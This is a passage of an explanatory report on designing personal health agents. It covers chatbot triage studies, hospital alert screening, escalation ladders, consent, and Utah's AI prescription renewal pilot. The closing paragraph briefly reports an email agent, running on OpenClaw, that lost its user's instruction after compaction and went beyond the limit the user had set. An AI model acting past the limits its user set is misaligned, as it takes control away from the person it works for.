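An agent may also have to judge how urgently a user needs care, for example when they mention a symptom in a message. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies, the tool recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. It also recommended too much care in 65% of responses to non-urgent cases, usually by suggesting a doctor's appointment.

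The 52% miss rate for emergencies comes from only two conditions, asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In a separate test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, the tool missed none. So the result shows a serious weakness with some worsening conditions, but it doesn't show that the tool misses half of all emergencies.

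*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the original instructions, the models underestimated 17% of the emergencies. The rate rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, then fell to 21% when the models had to answer the same messages with a single letter.

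The scoring placed all the free-text misses in the 24-to-48-hour category. But in the asthma and ketoacidosis cases described only by symptoms, the models recommended getting care that day, and often going to an emergency department if a condition was met, such as a high ketone reading. A doctor who reviewed a sample thought this advice was appropriate. It may work in a conversation, where the patient can report the reading and get a new recommendation, but someone who reads a notice once and puts the phone away may never check whether the condition is met. An agent that gives conditional advice should therefore follow up.

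More recent models still make mistakes. In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues asked three consumer chatbots 150 questions about breathing problems (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*). Among the 50 questions that required emergency care, ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough in 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. The researchers chose equal numbers of low-, moderate- and high-risk questions, so these rates don't measure how often ordinary users would receive dangerous advice. None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra, which may do better.

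Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, tested 22 OpenAI models, up to GPT-5.2, and found no overall improvement with newer releases. When the models were wrong, they usually recommended more care than was needed. Taking the least urgent of ten answers raised average accuracy by four percentage points, but only 2 of the 45 cases were emergencies, so the results are weak evidence of how often this method would miss one. A designer shouldn't use it to decide whether an agent should warn someone.

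The models' stated confidence doesn't help either. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots underestimated 23 emergencies and reported high confidence every time, so a rule to ask for help only when confidence was low would have caught none of these mistakes. The chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6% of all rated answers.

### What happens when people use the advice

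We also can't tell from a model's accuracy how well people will do with its help. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or, as a control group, whatever source they preferred. On their own, the models chose the right level of care in 56% of cases on average. People using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group, and were worse than the control group at identifying relevant conditions.

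Information got lost in both directions between users and models. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined, the user's first message left out important details. The models usually mentioned a relevant condition, but users often didn't include it in their final answer. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

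The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are now old. Newer ones may ask better questions, and an agent can look up details that people forget to mention, such as their medicines. But users still have to understand the advice and act on it. A developer should therefore test health notices on people and record what they decide to do, as well as checking that the text is medically correct.

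### What to report and when to measure again

The agent should report a reading when doing so could lead to a useful action. Harvard Health's *Tracking your afib with a smart watch?* advises people with atrial fibrillation to agree on a plan for alerts with their doctor in advance. The user in the running example could do the same when setting up the agent. A standard threshold might be wrong for this user, for instance because some blood-pressure tablets slow the pulse.

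The following settings are a starting point for that conversation. A clinician should check them, and they apply only when the user has no warning symptoms.

| Finding | First step | Message |
|---|---|---|
| One irregular pulse reading | Measure again every 15 minutes | None unless the irregularity continues |
| Five of six readings irregular | Stop waiting for more readings | A separate notice that day, with a next step |
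| Slightly raised pulse for three nights | Check the sensor and any recent change in medicine | One line in the morning summary |
| No usable readings for a day | Check the battery and strap | One line saying when monitoring stopped |

The agent should repeat measurements without alerting the user when possible. In the study by Tran and colleagues, the watch prompted people to hold still before it confirmed an abnormal reading, and such a prompt could itself cause worry. The last row is meant to prevent false reassurance.

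### Wording a notice

None of these studies compared different wordings, so the advice here is an inference from how people and models go wrong. Suppose the watch finds an irregular pulse in five of six readings, and the agent sends this:

> Possible atrial fibrillation detected! This condition can cause a stroke. Your other readings look normal, so you're probably fine. Ask me anything, any time.

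The notice frightens the user and then reassures them without good reason, since normal readings of other kinds don't rule out atrial fibrillation. It also invites endless questions but doesn't suggest anything that would settle the matter. A better version would be:

> Your watch found an irregular pulse in five of six readings this afternoon. This may be atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm problem that doctors can treat, but extra heartbeats or a loose strap can also cause it. In one large study, about one in three people who got a similar notice and then wore a heart monitor had atrial fibrillation. Checking your pulse again at home won't confirm or rule it out. Please contact your doctor's office by tomorrow evening and ask whether you need an ECG. I can request an appointment and attach the readings. If you have chest pain, trouble breathing, fainting, sudden weakness or trouble speaking,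 call 911 now, even if your watch shows a normal pulse.

This version says what the watch measured, how likely the condition is and what to do by when. "One in three" is easier to picture than a predictive value, but the developer should replace that figure with one based on the results of its own notices among users of a similar age. If the developer has no good figure, the agent should say that the reading can't show how likely the condition is. The deadline should come from the plan agreed with the doctor.

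The notice gives one main step and keeps the emergency instruction separate. If the user hasn't contacted the doctor by the deadline, the agent should remind them once, then follow any arrangement they have made for involving someone else.

### Responding to repeated checking

The first time the user asks about a reading, the agent should answer properly. If they ask again an hour later, it should first find out whether anything has changed, because the second question may contain a new symptom. If nothing has changed, it can reply:

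> I don't have any new information since your last question. The plan is still to speak to your doctor tomorrow. Has anything changed, such as new pain or trouble breathing?

This keeps the agent from giving a slightly more comforting answer each time. But the agent shouldn't refuse to answer or stop users from seeing their own readings. Zaboski and colleagues point out that an environment that never answers isn't ideal either, and that finding the right balance takes clinical judgement.

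If the user keeps returning to the same worry for several days, the agent could mention the pattern and offer to help arrange an appointment about it. It shouldn't diagnose an anxiety disorder from the number of questions, since a person with an undiagnosed illness might also ask many times. A user already in treatment could agree with their therapist on how the agent should respond. Nobody has shown that these replies reduce checking, so a developer should test whether they do, and whether they discourage anyone from reporting a real emergency.

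### Symptoms that bypass every cap

Some symptoms require an immediate message, whatever the time and however many notices the user has already received. The agent should check for them before it estimates urgency itself. They include:

- chest pain or pressure, or fainting
- severe trouble breathing, asthma that a reliever inhaler doesn't ease, or coughing up a lot of blood
- a drooping face, sudden weakness, trouble speaking or a sudden severe headache
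- swelling of the face or throat
- fever with confusion or a stiff neck
- vomiting, fast breathing or unusual drowsiness in someone with diabetes
- severe abdominal pain during pregnancy
- sudden eye pain with loss of vision
- thoughts of suicide or self-harm

This list draws partly on emergencies in the chatbot studies, including *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*. It isn't complete, and a clinician should write the final version.

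Normal readings must not cancel the warning. In one case Ramaswamy and colleagues tested, a patient reported suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT Health showed a crisis-help banner in all 16 responses when the prompt contained no test results, and in none when it included normal results. Reassurance from other people shouldn't cancel the warning either. In borderline cases, the tool was more likely to change its advice when the prompt included a remark from family or friends that played down the symptoms. An agent that reads the user's messages could easily come across such a remark.

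A message may also leave it unclear whether there is an emergency. If the user writes to a friend that their chest "feels a bit tight", the agent can't tell whether the user has a cold or a heart attack. *CARE-Bench* (2026) suggests responding to vague symptoms with targeted questions and brief safety precautions instead of a long answer covering every possibility. Here, the agent could immediately ask, "Does your chest feel tight now? If it does, or you have trouble breathing, call 911."

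The software should choose the emergency number based on the user's current location. In one conversation in the study by Bean and colleagues, a model gave a user in the UK an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

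## Sending warnings to another person first, and making sure someone responds

Even a well-written health notice works only if the user sees it, believes it and acts on it. Hospitals often send a warning first to someone whose job is to deal with it. That person can discard false alarms before they disturb anyone else, and making one person responsible for a warning makes it easier to check whether it got a response.

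### Screening alerts before they reach the ward

Kaiser Permanente, a health insurer that also runs hospitals, uses this design at 21 hospitals in Northern California. Its Advance Alert Monitor predicts which patients on ordinary wards are likely to die there or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care. Escobar (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, describes the steps:

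1. Every hour, software estimates each patient's risk from vital signs, laboratory results, existing illnesses and other data. It raises an alert when the risk of deterioration in the next 12 hours reaches 8%.
2. The alert goes to a specially trained nurse who works remotely. Ward staff don't see it. The nurse reads the patient's record and decides whether someone at the hospital needs to act.
3. If so, the remote nurse contacts the hospital's rapid-response nurse, a role that is staffed at all hours and has no regular patients.
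4. The rapid-response nurse assesses the patient in a standard way and contacts the patient's physician.
5. The physician can move the patient to intensive care, call in palliative care specialists, or both.
6. The remote nurse keeps following the patient and checks that the hospital completes the agreed steps.

A patient at the alert threshold has an 8% chance of deteriorating in the next 12 hours, so calling a doctor after every alert would usually be unnecessary. The long warning time lets someone screen the alerts first, which wouldn't be possible with a cardiac arrest alarm. The software raises about one new alert a day for every 35 patients and detects 49% of deteriorations, so ward staff still have to notice the rest.

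Where the programme was running, 15.8% of patients who reached the threshold died within 30 days of the alert, compared with 20.4% where nobody received the alerts. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). Escobar estimates that the programme prevented three deaths per 1,000 ward patients.

The study was not randomised. Kaiser introduced the programme gradually, mostly in an order that suited its implementation teams, and the comparison group included patients from the year before it began, so care might have been improving anyway. Death rates hardly changed among patients who never reached the threshold, which is some evidence against a general improvement. But Escobar found no consistent change in treatment or monitoring that could explain the result, and doesn't rule out a broad change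 in the hospitals' culture. The study also can't show how much the remote nurses contributed, because it evaluated the whole programme at once.

The Epic Sepsis Model, by contrast, became widespread as a prediction tool, and each hospital had to decide what to do with its alerts. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, the independent evaluation that found it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, also reported an area under the curve of 0.63. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a patient who will develop sepsis than to one who won't, and guessing would achieve 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic and the evaluators defined sepsis differently, and Epic had relied on billing codes.

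Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own patients' records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one.

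The new version still produces many false alarms. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce the number of alerts but wouldn't make them more accurate. The threshold score that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

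Kaiser's model had an area under the curve of 0.82, no higher than the new Epic model's worst result. The two models predict different events, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Kaiser's lower death rate didn't come from unusually accurate predictions. Wong and colleagues recommend that hospitals add a step, such as a bedside nurse's check, to separate true alerts from false ones. They did not study whether the new Epic model saves lives.

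### Giving each warning an agreed response

Hospitals also use simpler early-warning scores that tell staff how to respond at each level. In the current British version, the National Early Warning Score, nurses give points for abnormal breathing, oxygen level, blood pressure, pulse, alertness and temperature, and for patients who need extra oxygen. The total determines the response:

| Score | Next measurements | Response |
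|---|---|---|
| 0 | Within 12 hours | Routine monitoring |
| 1 to 4 | Within 4 to 6 hours | A registered nurse decides whether the patient needs closer monitoring or more care |
| 3 for any single measurement | Within an hour | The ward's medical team reviews the patient |
| 5 or 6 | Within an hour | A clinician skilled in acute illness reviews the patient urgently |
| 7 or more | Continuous | A team with critical-care skills makes an emergency assessment |

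Hospitals often send a rapid-response team to a patient with a high score. The evidence that these teams save lives is mixed. The MERIT trial, published in 2005, randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals to introduce a team or continue as before. Staff in hospitals with teams made more emergency calls, but the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned intensive-care admissions did not fall significantly. Staff often didn't call the team even when a patient met the criteria for calling it.

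*A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients* attributes most such failures to the steps before the team arrives, which depend on individual bedside staff to raise the alarm. One remedy is for software to call the team. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017) tested this in two ward areas of a British hospital in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*. Deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients (8.1%) to 147 among 2,263 (6.5%), but other changes over time could have contributed.

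Randomised trials have found different effects on deaths. Escobar describes one by Kollef and colleagues, in which automatic alerts to a rapid-response team shortened hospital stays but did not reduce deaths or intensive-care admissions. A much larger trial, summarised by NEJM Journal Watch, tested software that analysed nurses' notes, and covered 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions. In the units that used the software, 0.55% of patients died, compared with 0.95% in the others. The smaller trial may have missed a modest effect on deaths. Nurses' notes might also show that a nurse is worried before the patient's vital signs change much.

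Automated alerts don't help if staff ignore them. Escobar also cites a study by Bedoya and colleagues in which an automated early-warning score changed neither deaths nor intensive-care admissions. The number of alerts frustrated clinicians, and frontline nurses largely ignored the score.

### Confirming that someone has the message

Laboratories have a strict procedure for results that may require immediate treatment, such as a potassium level high enough to stop the heart. American accreditation rules require hospitals to define which results are critical, who reports them, to whom and how quickly. Typically, a technician phones the clinician responsible for the patient within a set time, perhaps 30 minutes. The clinician reads back the patient's name and the result, and the technician records who took the call and when. If nobody answers, the technician calls the next person on a list,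 such as the doctor on call.

Having the recipient read a message back takes a few seconds and catches mistakes. Barenfanger and colleagues reported in 2004 that it revealed errors in 29 of 822 telephone calls from laboratories (3.5%). Automatically paging the responsible doctor can also speed up treatment. In a randomised trial that Kuperman and colleagues published in 1999, it reduced the median time before treatment was ordered from 1.6 hours to 1.0. The trial found no significant difference in adverse events, so the benefit to patients is less certain than the gain in speed.

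An agent can easily mistake delivery for a response. A "read" receipt shows that someone opened the message, but not that the pharmacist has agreed to look into the question. Even a reply such as "that's fine" may be ambiguous if the message mentioned two drugs. The agent should ask the pharmacist to confirm that they will look into the question, and when the answer comes, the agent should repeat it back: "You've confirmed that the new drug is safe with the blood-pressure tablet at these doses. Is that right?"

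### Letting patients and families raise the alarm

All these systems can miss a patient whose chart looks stable but whose family can see that something is wrong. England's Martha's Rule gives patients, families and staff a way to request an urgent review from a different team. It is named after Martha Mills, who died of sepsis in 2021, aged 13. People made more than 19,000 calls between September 2024 and July 2026, including a record 1,678 in July, according to Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026).

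NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) gives a breakdown of the first 13,481 calls:

| Who called | Calls | Share about acute deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 60% |

Of the calls, 2,504 (19%) concerned a deterioration and led to a transfer or another change in treatment. Many of the remaining calls were useful too. Of the 9,145 that weren't about acute deterioration, 37% raised other clinical concerns, such as a delayed test or a problem with medicines, and another 37% were about poor communication.

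The early-warning score would often have missed these patients. From June 2025 to March 2026, staff had recorded a score before 2,255 of the deterioration calls, and in 81% of those calls the score was too low to trigger a review. More than two-thirds of the low-score calls still led to a transfer or a change in treatment. But without the call, ward staff might still have acted later, and there is no comparison group to show how many patients would have come to harm. NHS England advises caution in interpreting these figures.

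The number of calls from families has been manageable. There were 1,180 in March 2026, or about one for every 1,270 hospital admissions. Use may be low partly because some families don't know about the number or hesitate to challenge the staff. A pilot in the emergency departments of seven hospital trusts received 69 calls between September 2025 and March 2026 and needed no additional clinical staff. The NHS plans to extend the scheme to all emergency departments by March 2028.

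An agent's user needs a similar way to bypass the agent's judgement, such as a "talk to a person" button that works without the agent first deciding whether the concern is justified.

### Reviewing advice before the patient receives it

A pharmacist normally checks a prescription before the patient gets the drug. This differs from sending the doctor another alert because the pharmacist has time set aside for the check and can refuse to dispense the drug until someone answers their question.

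The PINCER trial, which Avery and colleagues published in 2012, tested what a pharmacist adds to a computer's warnings. Software searched patient records at 72 English general practices for risky prescriptions. Half the practices received only the computer's feedback, while the others also had a pharmacist who worked with staff to correct the problems. Six months later, at the practices with a pharmacist, patients with a history of stomach ulcers had 42% lower odds of being prescribed certain painkillers without a protective drug. People with asthma had 27% lower odds of being prescribed beta-blockers, and older people taking certain heart and blood-pressure drugs had 49% lower odds of missing blood tests. Because both groups received the computer's feedback, the difference is good evidence for giving someone the job of acting on it.

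In 2025, Google researchers tested a similar arrangement for AI consultations. They used a version of AMIE, their conversational medical system, that could interview patients but not give them individual advice. It drafted a diagnosis, a plan and a message, which a primary care doctor could edit before anything went to the patient. Across 60 simulated cases, AMIE's interviews and draft plans were better than those of nurse practitioners, physician assistants and doctors working under the same restriction. The final decisions were also better, and review took doctors less time than full consultations had in earlier work.

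That comparison probably underestimates the clinicians, who don't normally have to interview a patient without giving advice. The patients were also actors. A doctor who reviews a draft can miss what the patient left out or, like the physicians in the Pakistani trial, accept the AI's errors. As models improve, reviewers may correct fewer errors and serve mainly as the people accountable for the decision. Whether their review justifies the delay depends on the task, and some medical systems already act without it within narrow limits.

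### An escalation ladder for the second drug

An escalation ladder is a list of people to contact in order, with a time limit for each to respond before the next is contacted. The medical designs suggest five parts: screening, a named owner, a deadline, a fallback and feedback. No study has tested this combination for a personal agent, so the ladder below is a design proposal.

Suppose the specialist's prescription for the second drug arrives at 2 p.m. on a Friday, with the first dose due at 8 p.m.

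| Time | Who is responsible | What the agent does | When it moves on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | The agent | Blocks the order, then checks the medicine list and whether the specialist's letter already deals with the interaction | The question remains open |
| 2:05 | The user's pharmacist | Sends both drug names, the doses and one question; tells the user that it hasn't ordered the new drug and who is checking | The pharmacist hasn't accepted by 3:00 |
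| 3:00 | The specialist's office | Asks the same question and says that the pharmacist hasn't replied | Nobody has accepted by 4:30 |
| 4:30 | A 24-hour pharmacist or nurse line | Gives the user the number and a short summary to read out | The user has no answer by 7:00 |
| 7:00 | The user | Says plainly that nobody has answered and the drug is still not ordered, and explains where to get urgent care | The agent keeps the matter open until someone resolves it |

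The first check can save time. If the specialist has written that the user should take both drugs and have a blood test in a week, the pharmacist needs to see that sentence. The agent still shouldn't approve the combination itself, because it may have misunderstood the letter or may have an incomplete list of medicines.

A pharmacist who accepts the question at 2:30 may still not answer it, so the agent should agree on a time for the answer and resume escalating if none has come by then. Once someone has answered, the agent should cancel its other requests. If two people give conflicting answers, it should send both answers to the specialist who prescribed the drug and keep the order blocked.

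Adding contacts helps only if they aren't all unavailable for the same reason. Suppose each of three contacts has a 70% chance of responding in time. If they respond independently, the probability that nobody responds is 0.3³, or 2.7%. But if two of them, the pharmacy and the specialist's office, are closed for a holiday, that probability rises to 30%. The last contact should be a service that is open when the others are closed.

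The next step after the answer is feedback, which *Incorporating a real-time automatic alerting system based on electronic medical records* lists as a standard part of a rapid-response system. If the pharmacist says that this combination is safe for the user at the current doses, the agent should record the answer with the date and the doses. It can then avoid repeating the question at every refill but ask again if a dose changes.

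### Consent, privacy and missing contacts

The user should choose the contacts before anything goes wrong, and decide separately what each may learn. A user may be happy for a sister to know that they haven't answered an urgent message, but not that they take a particular drug. Each contact has to agree too, since a friend who doesn't expect the message may ignore it. The agent shouldn't pick a contact from the user's recent messages, because the person they write to most could be an abusive partner or their boss.

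Take the irregular-pulse notice, which asked the user to contact a doctor by the next evening. If the user hasn't responded after the reminder, the agent could send the agreed contact this:

> Sam asked me to contact you if an important message went unanswered. Please ask Sam to check the messages from their assistant today. Reply "yes" if you can do this. If you can't, I'll try the next person on Sam's list.

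The message to the friend doesn't disclose any health information, and it asks for something a friend can do. Interpreting a heart rhythm remains the doctor's job. The agent should send the message only after a serious finding, because people ignore their phones for many ordinary reasons. If the user has reported an emergency symptom, messaging a friend must not delay the instruction to call 911.

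If no contact accepts, the agent should tell the user that nobody has taken the matter on. Marking it "escalated" would falsely reassure the user that someone is handling it, which the escalation ladder is supposed to prevent. Sending contacts a test message during setup and every few months afterward would reveal wrong numbers and friends who no longer want the role.

Some users have no regular doctor to put on the list. The agent can help them choose a substitute in advance, such as an insurer's nurse line, a community health centre, an urgent-care clinic or a pharmacist who takes questions from the public. It should check opening hours and tell the user about any charge, because a user without insurance may otherwise find out at 7 p.m. on a Friday that the only option left costs $200.

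### Who would staff and pay for the screening

Hospitals already employ nurses who can screen alerts, but developers of consumer agents usually have no staff to do this. Escobar notes that Kaiser spreads the cost of its remote nurses over 21 hospitals and that many other hospitals may not be able to afford this.

A large consumer service could have nurses screen warnings first at a low cost per user. If irregular-pulse notices continued all year at the rate seen in the Apple Heart Study, a million users would generate about 16,000. Screening them at 15 minutes each would take about 4,000 hours of nursing time. Keeping one nurse on duty around the clock would provide 8,760 hours a year and, at an assumed $60 an hour, cost about $526,000, or 53 cents per user. A service with 10,000 users would need the same round-the-clock coverage and would pay about $53 per user.

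These figures cover only one kind of notice and leave out software, management and insurance. An agent that alerted the nurses to every slightly raised pulse would cost far more. A language model could review each case first, which would reduce the workload further, but the service would still need someone who can speak to a worried user and arrange care. In the United States, that person generally also needs a licence valid in the user's state.

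It is less clear who has a reason to pay. Kaiser is both the insurer and the hospital, so it keeps the savings when it prevents a stay in intensive care. A developer that hired nurses would pay for the screening, but the user's insurer would receive most of the savings. Insurers or employers could plausibly pay instead, but many users wouldn't want either to see their pulse readings. An insurer might also prefer the nurses to recommend less care, while a company that sells online consultations would profit if they recommended more. Subscriptions would avoid some of these conflicts but leave out people who can't afford them, who may also be the least likely to have a doctor.

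A developer that can't pay for screening can still build the ladder from services its users already have. It should then tell users during setup that no nurse or doctor is watching their readings, because people who wear a health monitor all day could easily assume that one is.

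## Letting the agent act alone within fixed limits

Screening nurses cost money and approval requests take people's time, so it would be useful if an agent could safely do routine work alone. Medicine has several arrangements in which people decide in advance what a nurse, a pharmacist or a machine may do without asking, and when control returns to someone else.

### Medical permissions to act alone

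| Arrangement | What may happen without case-by-case approval | What ends the permission | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing order for vaccines | A nurse vaccinates any patient who meets written criteria | A listed reason not to vaccinate, or the order's expiry | The nurse records the dose in the patient's chart |
| Pharmacist protocol for blood pressure | A pharmacist starts drugs and changes doses under an agreement with the patient's doctor | A problem that the protocol doesn't cover | The doctor, through notes on each visit |
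| Automated insulin delivery | A pump adjusts the background dose and adds limited corrections | Loss of sensor readings, or the wearer switching it off | The wearer, through alarms |
| Autonomous eye screening | Software gives a result without an eye specialist | Unusable photographs, or a patient outside the approved group | The clinic and the patient |
| MASAI breast screening | An AI risk score lets one radiologist read a scan instead of two | A score in the highest category | The radiologists, who see the score |

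A randomised trial that Dexter and colleagues published in 2004 directly compared acting with asking. Hospital software identified patients who were due for a flu or pneumococcal vaccine, then either reminded the doctor or gave the nurse a standing order to vaccinate. With standing orders, 42% of eligible patients received the flu vaccine and 51% the pneumococcal vaccine, compared with 30% and 31% with reminders. But vaccination needs only a short checklist, so the result may not apply to decisions that take more judgement.

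Pharmacists can also do well with wider authority. Victor and colleagues (2018) studied 319 Black men with high blood pressure, all customers of 52 Los Angeles barbershops. In some shops, pharmacists met the men and prescribed drugs under an agreement with their doctors. In the others, barbers encouraged the men to see a doctor. After six months, systolic pressure had fallen by 27 points in the pharmacist group and 9 in the other. The pharmacists also saw the men often and in a convenient place, so their authority to prescribe explains only part of the difference.

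Insulin is a harder case because nobody can take back a dose. Too much can make a person with type 1 diabetes lose consciousness, and too little can cause ketoacidosis. In one widely used system, Control-IQ, a sensor measures glucose every five minutes and an algorithm adjusts the pump. When the algorithm predicts high glucose, it can add 60% of the calculated correction dose, at most once an hour. When it predicts low glucose, it stops the background insulin. The wearer still has to enter meals. If readings stop for about 20 minutes, the pump returns to a rate that the wearer and their clinician set in advance. Switching off instead would be dangerous because the wearer would get no insulin.

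Brown and colleagues (2019) tested this system on 168 people for six months. Time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71% among those who used it and stayed at 59% in the control group. Nobody had severe hypoglycemia, but one person using the system developed ketoacidosis. The trial was too small to measure the rate of such rare events.

Autonomous eye screening has narrower limits. The software IDx-DR, which American regulators authorised in 2018, examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. It is for adults aged 22 or over with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of this damage. Patients with a positive result are referred to an eye specialist, and those with a negative result are screened again in 12 months. In the main trial, of 900 people, the software detected 87% of those with more than mild damage and correctly cleared 91% of the rest. The repeat screening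 matters because the software misses about one in eight people with more than mild damage.

A later trial by Wolf and colleagues (2024) offered autonomous screening to patients aged 8 to 21 during clinic visits. All of them completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of patients who were instead referred to an eye specialist. But only 16 of the 25 screened patients with abnormal results then saw a specialist. Similarly, an agent can do its own part correctly and refer the user to someone, but the user may never see that person.

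In MASAI, the AI never cleared a woman alone. It scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read every scan, and a second read only those that scored 10. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The trial aimed to show that the rate of cancers diagnosed between screening rounds would not rise by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. That meets the target, but the fall could be due to chance (p = 0.41). The opening of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents fewer such cancers as a benefit without mentioning this uncertainty.

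Sensitivity rose significantly with AI-supported screening, from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. AI-supported screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screening rounds, so most of the additional cancers probably would not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may still save lives, though some might never have caused harm.

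### AI prescription renewals in Utah

The closest medical precedent for the agent's refills is a trial in Utah. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to renew prescriptions there for $4 each, under an agreement in which the state suspends some of its rules. A renewal authorises further supplies after the refills that a prescriber has already authorised run out.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties had signed in October 2025, lists 192 eligible drugs. The process has four main steps:

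1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the label of their current medicine.
2. The software checks a national prescription network. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it sends the case to a doctor.
3. It asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and blood tests.
4. It sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy, or passes the case to a doctor if something falls outside its guidelines.

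The AI can't start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and refer it to a doctor. After a limited number of renewals, patients must see a clinician. The agreement lasts 12 months, with one possible extension, and either the state or the company can end it at any time.

Medicines eligible for AI refills can still cause harm. Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) describes the trial as excluding high-risk medicines, but the list of eligible medicines includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms.

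Doctors review the first 250 patients' renewals before the pharmacy receives them and the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards. After that, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) instead describes the first two thresholds as applying separately to each group of medicines. That would be safer, because good results from renewing blood-pressure tablets are weak evidence about renewing antidepressants.

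#### Results so far

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and some of the disagreements in the other 9% may have been minor or the doctor's mistake. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic's own analyses rated the AI's disagreements with doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at most. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

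From January to September, the latest period with figures, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests. Nonalgorithmic doesn't break down the rest, so the figure doesn't show whether the limits were working well or the service was hard to use. The state has recruited ten volunteer clinicians to review the results. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI over safety, but calculating an error rate would require the total number reviewed.

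Doctronic reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. Even if follow-up of 600 patients who received renewals had found no harm, the true rate of harm could plausibly be as high as 1 in 200. Doctors were still reviewing every order in July, so at least the earlier results come from an AI working under supervision.

#### The dispute over safeguards

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after it was made, and in April called for its immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was reviewing every refill, and the trial continued. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that none of the five AI specialists who oversee the programme is a doctor.

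A more specific objection is that the AI may lack information it needs. Some of the drugs, such as levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid, require blood tests. Jaiswal and colleagues note in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that public documents don't show that the system has access to test results or doctors' notes. The AI asks patients about tests, but a patient may not know that a result was abnormal, and the system can't escalate a case because of a result it never receives.

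The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy responds in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) by comparing the AI with ordinary renewals, which are often made with incomplete information. The comparison is fair, since doctors frequently renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, and patients who can't get a renewal may stop taking a drug they need. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) calls the safeguards meaningful. But a doctor's office that knows the patient may at least have their notes, and the patient knows whom to hold responsible. With Doctronic, responsibility is spread among the developer, a reviewing doctor, the state, the pharmacy and the patient.

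Utah is nevertheless expanding its experiments. New trials include acne care and postpartum physical therapy, as Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*.

### Limits that exist only as instructions

The pump's software enforces its dose limits, and a pharmacy can refuse a renewal. Nothing similar enforced Summer Yue's instruction to her email agent, and compaction erased it. The agent ran on the open-source system OpenClaw. According to Goldman (2026), Yue had tested the agent for weeks, but only on an inbox too small to reveal the problem.

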